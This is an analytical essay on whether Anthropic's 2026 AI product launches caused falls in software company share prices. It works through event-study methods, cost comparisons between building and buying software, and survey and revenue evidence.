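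The recovery ended on 9 April, when software shares fell again after Anthropic said it would give only about 40 companies access to its Claude Mythos model, which had found thousands of security holes, according to Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Software stocks fall as Anthropic unveils latest AI model* (2026) reported that Palantir, ServiceNow and Intuit fell between 6% and 8% and Salesforce fell 3%, although the broader market rose. Almost nobody could buy Mythos, so the fall can't have reflected sales already being lost to it.

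On 5 May Anthropic unveiled agents for financial work such as reviewing balance sheets and drafting pitch decks, and "market intelligence stocks subsequently fell", according to Semafor's *Wall Street remains bullish on AI* (2026). This is the nearest episode to the clause of 28 May. The Star's *Anthropic deepens finance push as CEO Amodei warns of software disruption* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei warned at the launch event that some software firms may "go bust", and that a slide presented finance as next after coding. The warning also advertised Anthropic's own product, which would supposedly cause those failures.

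### How to separate a product from the market

A share can fall on the day of a product launch because the whole market fell. Economists deal with this through an event study, which subtracts the return they would have expected on that day anyway:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β (beta) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. A share with a β of 1.5 tends to fall 1.5% when the market falls 1%. α (alpha) is the share's usual daily drift, which is close to zero. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period so that the event doesn't distort them. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which studies AI model releases, uses the trading days from 250 to 30 days before each release. It also tries versions that allow for other known patterns, such as differences between small and large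 companies.

RELX on 3 February makes a good example. Its shares had dropped £3.38 to £22.49 by the afternoon, according to Stonor, in *RELX, Wolters Kluwer Shares Plunge on AI Competition Fears*, so they started from £25.87 and had fallen 13.1%. Take the S&P 500's 0.84% fall as a rough stand-in for the market, with a β of 1 and no drift:

- Expected fall: 0.84% of £25.87, or £0.22.
- Abnormal fall: £3.38 − £0.22 = £3.16, or 12.2%.

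If RELX usually moved twice as much as the market, the expected fall would be £0.43 and the abnormal fall would still be £2.95. A proper study of RELX would use a London index and closing prices. For FactSet, where both figures are from the American close, the same subtraction leaves an abnormal fall of 9.7% out of a total of 10.5%, so the market's movement explains very little of either company's fall.

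It is harder to show that the plug-ins caused the rest. Anthropic released them on a Friday and the crash came on Tuesday, so a study covering only the release day and the next trading day would have missed it. (Kahn dates the announcement to the Monday, which would make the timing fit better.) Investors may have been slow to notice because Anthropic had put the legal tool on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The pattern of the falls is better evidence than the timing. Companies that sell legal information and documents lost 13% to 20%, while Microsoft, which has a far larger software business, fell 2.9%. A general fear about technology would probably not have hit legal publishers so much harder than Microsoft.

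Other news overlapped with nearly every episode:

- **Analysts and earnings.** That same week, National Bank of Canada had cut its target price for Thomson Reuters from C$300 to C$190, as Marchese (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*, reported. The advertising group Publicis fell over 9% on 3 February, after publishing its results.
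- **Rival launches.** OpenAI released its own coding assistant on 5 February, the same day as Anthropic's finance update, according to Fortune (2026).
- **An earlier decline.** Thomson Reuters had lost nearly half its value over the previous 52 weeks, and Morningstar traced investors' AI worries about the legal publishers back to the summer of 2025.
- **A frightening essay.** On 23 February, the second day of the security sell-off, the Dow dropped 800 points. Fintool's *A Viral Substack Post Is Tanking the Stock Market* (2026), an AI-written news item, connects this with tariff worries and a widely shared story about mass white-collar layoffs in 2028.

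Interest rates also affect software stocks, because much of a software company's value comes from profits expected years from now. A profit of $100 ten years from now is worth $61 today at an interest rate of 5% and $56 at 6%, a drop of 9% without any change in the business. Subtracting the market's return removes only part of this effect, since most companies in the index depend less on distant profits.

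*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) shows how much the measured fall in share prices can depend on the days chosen. It covers eight companies that maintain or modernise old computer systems, including IBM and Accenture, around 24 February. Investors were then reacting to Anthropic's claims that Claude could modernise programs in COBOL, a language from 1959 that many banks still use. The companies' shares fell 6.4% more than expected from 23 to 25 February, but only 0.9% more than expected from 24 to 25 February. Nearly all of the extra fall therefore came on the 23rd, the day of the essay and the tariff worries.

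The study compared share prices with a benchmark of seven large software and cloud companies, which should remove the effect of any panic common to all seven. But banks and insurers also fell 2.6% more than the benchmark over the three days, although cheaper modernisation ought to help them, so something besides Anthropic's COBOL tool was probably pushing shares down. The benchmark could also hide a real effect, because it includes Salesforce, Adobe and ServiceNow. If Anthropic had hurt all software companies equally, the study would have found no effect on them.

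The consulting firm Prometeia added 13 AI news events from May 2025 to February 2026 to an earlier sample, according to FinTech Global's *Generative AI shifts from market boom to disruption risk*. In the ten days after the newer events, software and IT companies' returns averaged 0.75% below expectations, compared with 0.37% above for events from 2022 to 2025. Investors had clearly changed their minds about whether AI progress was good for software companies. The average shortfall is much smaller than the falls of early February, partly because it covers software firms that nobody thought Claude threatened.

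### Replacing the program, or the people who use it

A customer could ask an agent to build a substitute for a program and stop paying for the original. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) sets out the costs to compare: the subscription and the work of running the original, against building, checking, hosting and maintaining the substitute, moving the data across, and the expected cost of the substitute failing.

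Suppose a firm pays a software vendor $20 a month for each of 200 users, or $48,000 a year. An agent could write a replacement for $5,000 in tokens, and a programmer who costs $180,000 a year would spend a quarter of their time maintaining it, which adds $45,000. Building would then cost $50,000 in the first year, slightly more than buying. If the code were free, building would cost $45,000, slightly less than buying. Halving the maintenance instead would cut the cost to $27,500. Agents that maintain software are therefore a greater threat to this vendor than agents that write it quickly.

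The Craft suite is an open-source project to recreate well-known office and creative software, such as Photoshop, Word and Excel. In 12 days its contributors, who often used Claude, produced 12 applications and 2.6 million lines of code. But according to Malo and colleagues, the median application was 50% ready for real work, based on the project's own roadmaps.

AI could reduce a software vendor's revenue even if its customers keep using the software, because many vendors charge for each employee who has access. Jonathan McMullan of the fund manager Schroders told Reuters that AI threatens this model by letting businesses do more with fewer staff. If a customer pays $100 a month for each of 1,000 users and then needs only 800, the vendor loses 20% of that revenue. I see no easy way to avoid this loss under per-seat pricing, though a vendor can start charging for usage instead.

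Competition could also push prices down before any customer leaves. *Software's Big Sell-Off*, by the investment firm Bernstein, explains that if almost anyone can build a rival product, supply grows faster than demand and vendors have to charge less. The firm adds that agents able to handle complex, regulated work on their own were still limited to areas such as coding and customer service.

Dan Ives of the broker Wedbush, quoted by S&P Global, called the market's doomsday scenario "extremely overblown" because many customers won't put their data at risk by moving it. This argument is persuasive for a payroll system or a bank's ledger, where a mistake costs far more than the subscription. It is much weaker for a screen recorder or a PDF editor, and a software company can still lose revenue if a customer keeps the system but cancels a fifth of its seats.

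Software companies also sell AI. Thomson Reuters expected to spend more than $200 million on generative AI in both 2025 and 2026, and it argues that legal work needs authoritative sources and expert oversight as well as a good model. But many such companies pay a competitor for the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Vertical Software Rollout Threatens Enterprise AI Builders* (2026) described how Anthropic's industry-specific tools threaten companies that build their own products on Claude. These companies can keep all their customers and still earn less if they spend much of their revenue on tokens.

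Cheaper software may also lead businesses to buy more of it. In US data, a 10% fall in software prices is associated with a 20% rise in spending, according to The Economist's *Why software stocks like Salesforce, Workday, SAP and ServiceNow are getting pummelled*. Spending 20% more at prices 10% lower would buy about a third more software. But this is only a correlation, and the extra money could go to new companies, or to Anthropic, while established ones shrink.

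### Lower expectations and lost customers

A share price can collapse while every customer stays. At their peak, software valuations implied that revenue would grow by 15% to 20% a year in the medium term, Goldman Sachs estimated, and after the sell-off they implied only 5% to 10%. Take a company with $100 million of revenue and the midpoint of each range:

| Expected growth | Revenue after three years |
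|---|---|
| 17.5% a year | $162 million |
| 7.5% a year | $124 million |

If investors value the company at a fixed multiple of the revenue they expect in three years, its shares should fall by 23%, even though it has lost no sales and they still expect it to grow. The software index had fallen by about as much by early February.

The venture investor Tunguz wrote in 2026 that it was "too early to see revenue erosion" but that prices already included the risk. The median SaaS stock was then down 14% to 17% for the year, and HubSpot and Atlassian had each lost more than half their value. But the stocks of companies whose revenue was growing by more than 20% a year had risen.

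Software shares have recovered since May, though unevenly, which is evidence against the bleakest predictions. Intuit fell 12% on 26 August on fears about AI, according to *IGV Archives*, 24/7 Wall St.'s news page on IGV, a large fund of software shares. IGV was still down for the year in early September (Ehsan, 2026, *Investors Pulled $700 Million From IGV Hours Before Snowflake Reignited Software*). Software shares then rose quickly. By 6 October they were at their highest of 2026, and by 13 October a software fund had gained 41% since April (Ehsan, 2026, *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*), enough to reverse a 29% loss. In late November software shares were level with chip shares for the year, according to a Financial Times column in Arabic (Herbert, 2026, *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*).

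Anthropic's run rate more than doubled between April and October, while software shares also rose. If Claude had mainly been taking software companies' sales, investors should have become more worried as Anthropic's revenue grew. Part of the shares' 41% gain presumably reflects a rising market, which an event study would subtract, and part may just be a recovery from panic.

Jose (2026) reports in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* that rising earnings forecasts supported software stocks' October highs, and that several analysts concluded the fears of disruption had been largely overstated. Earnings are a weaker test of those fears than revenue, because a company can raise earnings by cutting staff. Some companies did report trouble with sales. Health Catalyst, a healthcare data firm, cut its 2026 revenue forecast by 5.7% in August, and its shares fell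 23% in a day. But the lower forecast doesn't show that its customers had moved to Claude.

Malo and colleagues found that packaged software rose from 46.3% of US private software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that companies built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. These figures end before Cowork existed. They also measure in-house software by developers' pay, so they would not show an increase if a team built twice as much on the same salaries.

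The best evidence that agents are reducing software companies' sales is a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, which Malo and colleagues cite. Of its 1,719 respondents, 32% said their organisation had skipped buying at least one software product or feature because its own staff could make the equivalent with coding agents. The survey didn't measure the money involved, and it counted skipping one feature the same as dropping a million-dollar system. In a separate survey of developers, 18.6% of those who build software in-house said they were replacing a paid vendor. Most were writing small scripts or tools for their own team.

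### Whose budget paid Anthropic

Several software stocks fell in mid-August after Bloomberg reported on Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. Investors worried that this revenue was coming out of software budgets, according to CFi.CN's *Anthropic二季收入超115亿 软件股集体大幅回调* (2026), a brief Chinese market report. GitLab, which sells tools to programmers, fell 4.5%, and the data company Elastic fell 3.9%.

Some of Anthropic's revenue is certainly money that businesses used to pay other software companies. The clearest case is businesses that switched from GitHub Copilot or Cursor to Claude Code. But the products that lost revenue this way were mostly other AI coding tools, and the money Cursor paid to model makers was already part of the AI industry's revenue.

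Much of the rest probably came from money that nobody had set aside for software. The average firm in Menlo Ventures' survey far overspent its AI budget, so it did not simply move money from one budget line to another. There is also little sign that companies paid for Claude Code by hiring fewer programmers. US job postings for software developers were far below their 2022 peak, but most of that fall came before ChatGPT, and they had risen 16% since January 2025, according to Malo and colleagues. Companies that overspent in 2026 may still look for savings when they plan their next budgets, and software subscriptions are an obvious place to cut.

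Software companies' losses also need not equal Anthropic's gains. In the example of the 200-user program, when a firm builds its own, the vendor loses $48,000 a year and the firm pays $5,000 once for tokens. If Anthropic's revenue growth of $30.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026 had come mainly from such cases, software companies would have lost several times that amount, and the loss would be very hard to miss in their accounts. When a customer cuts 200 seats because agents now do the work, Anthropic can gain more than the vendor loses, since agents that work all day may cost far more in tokens than the seats did.
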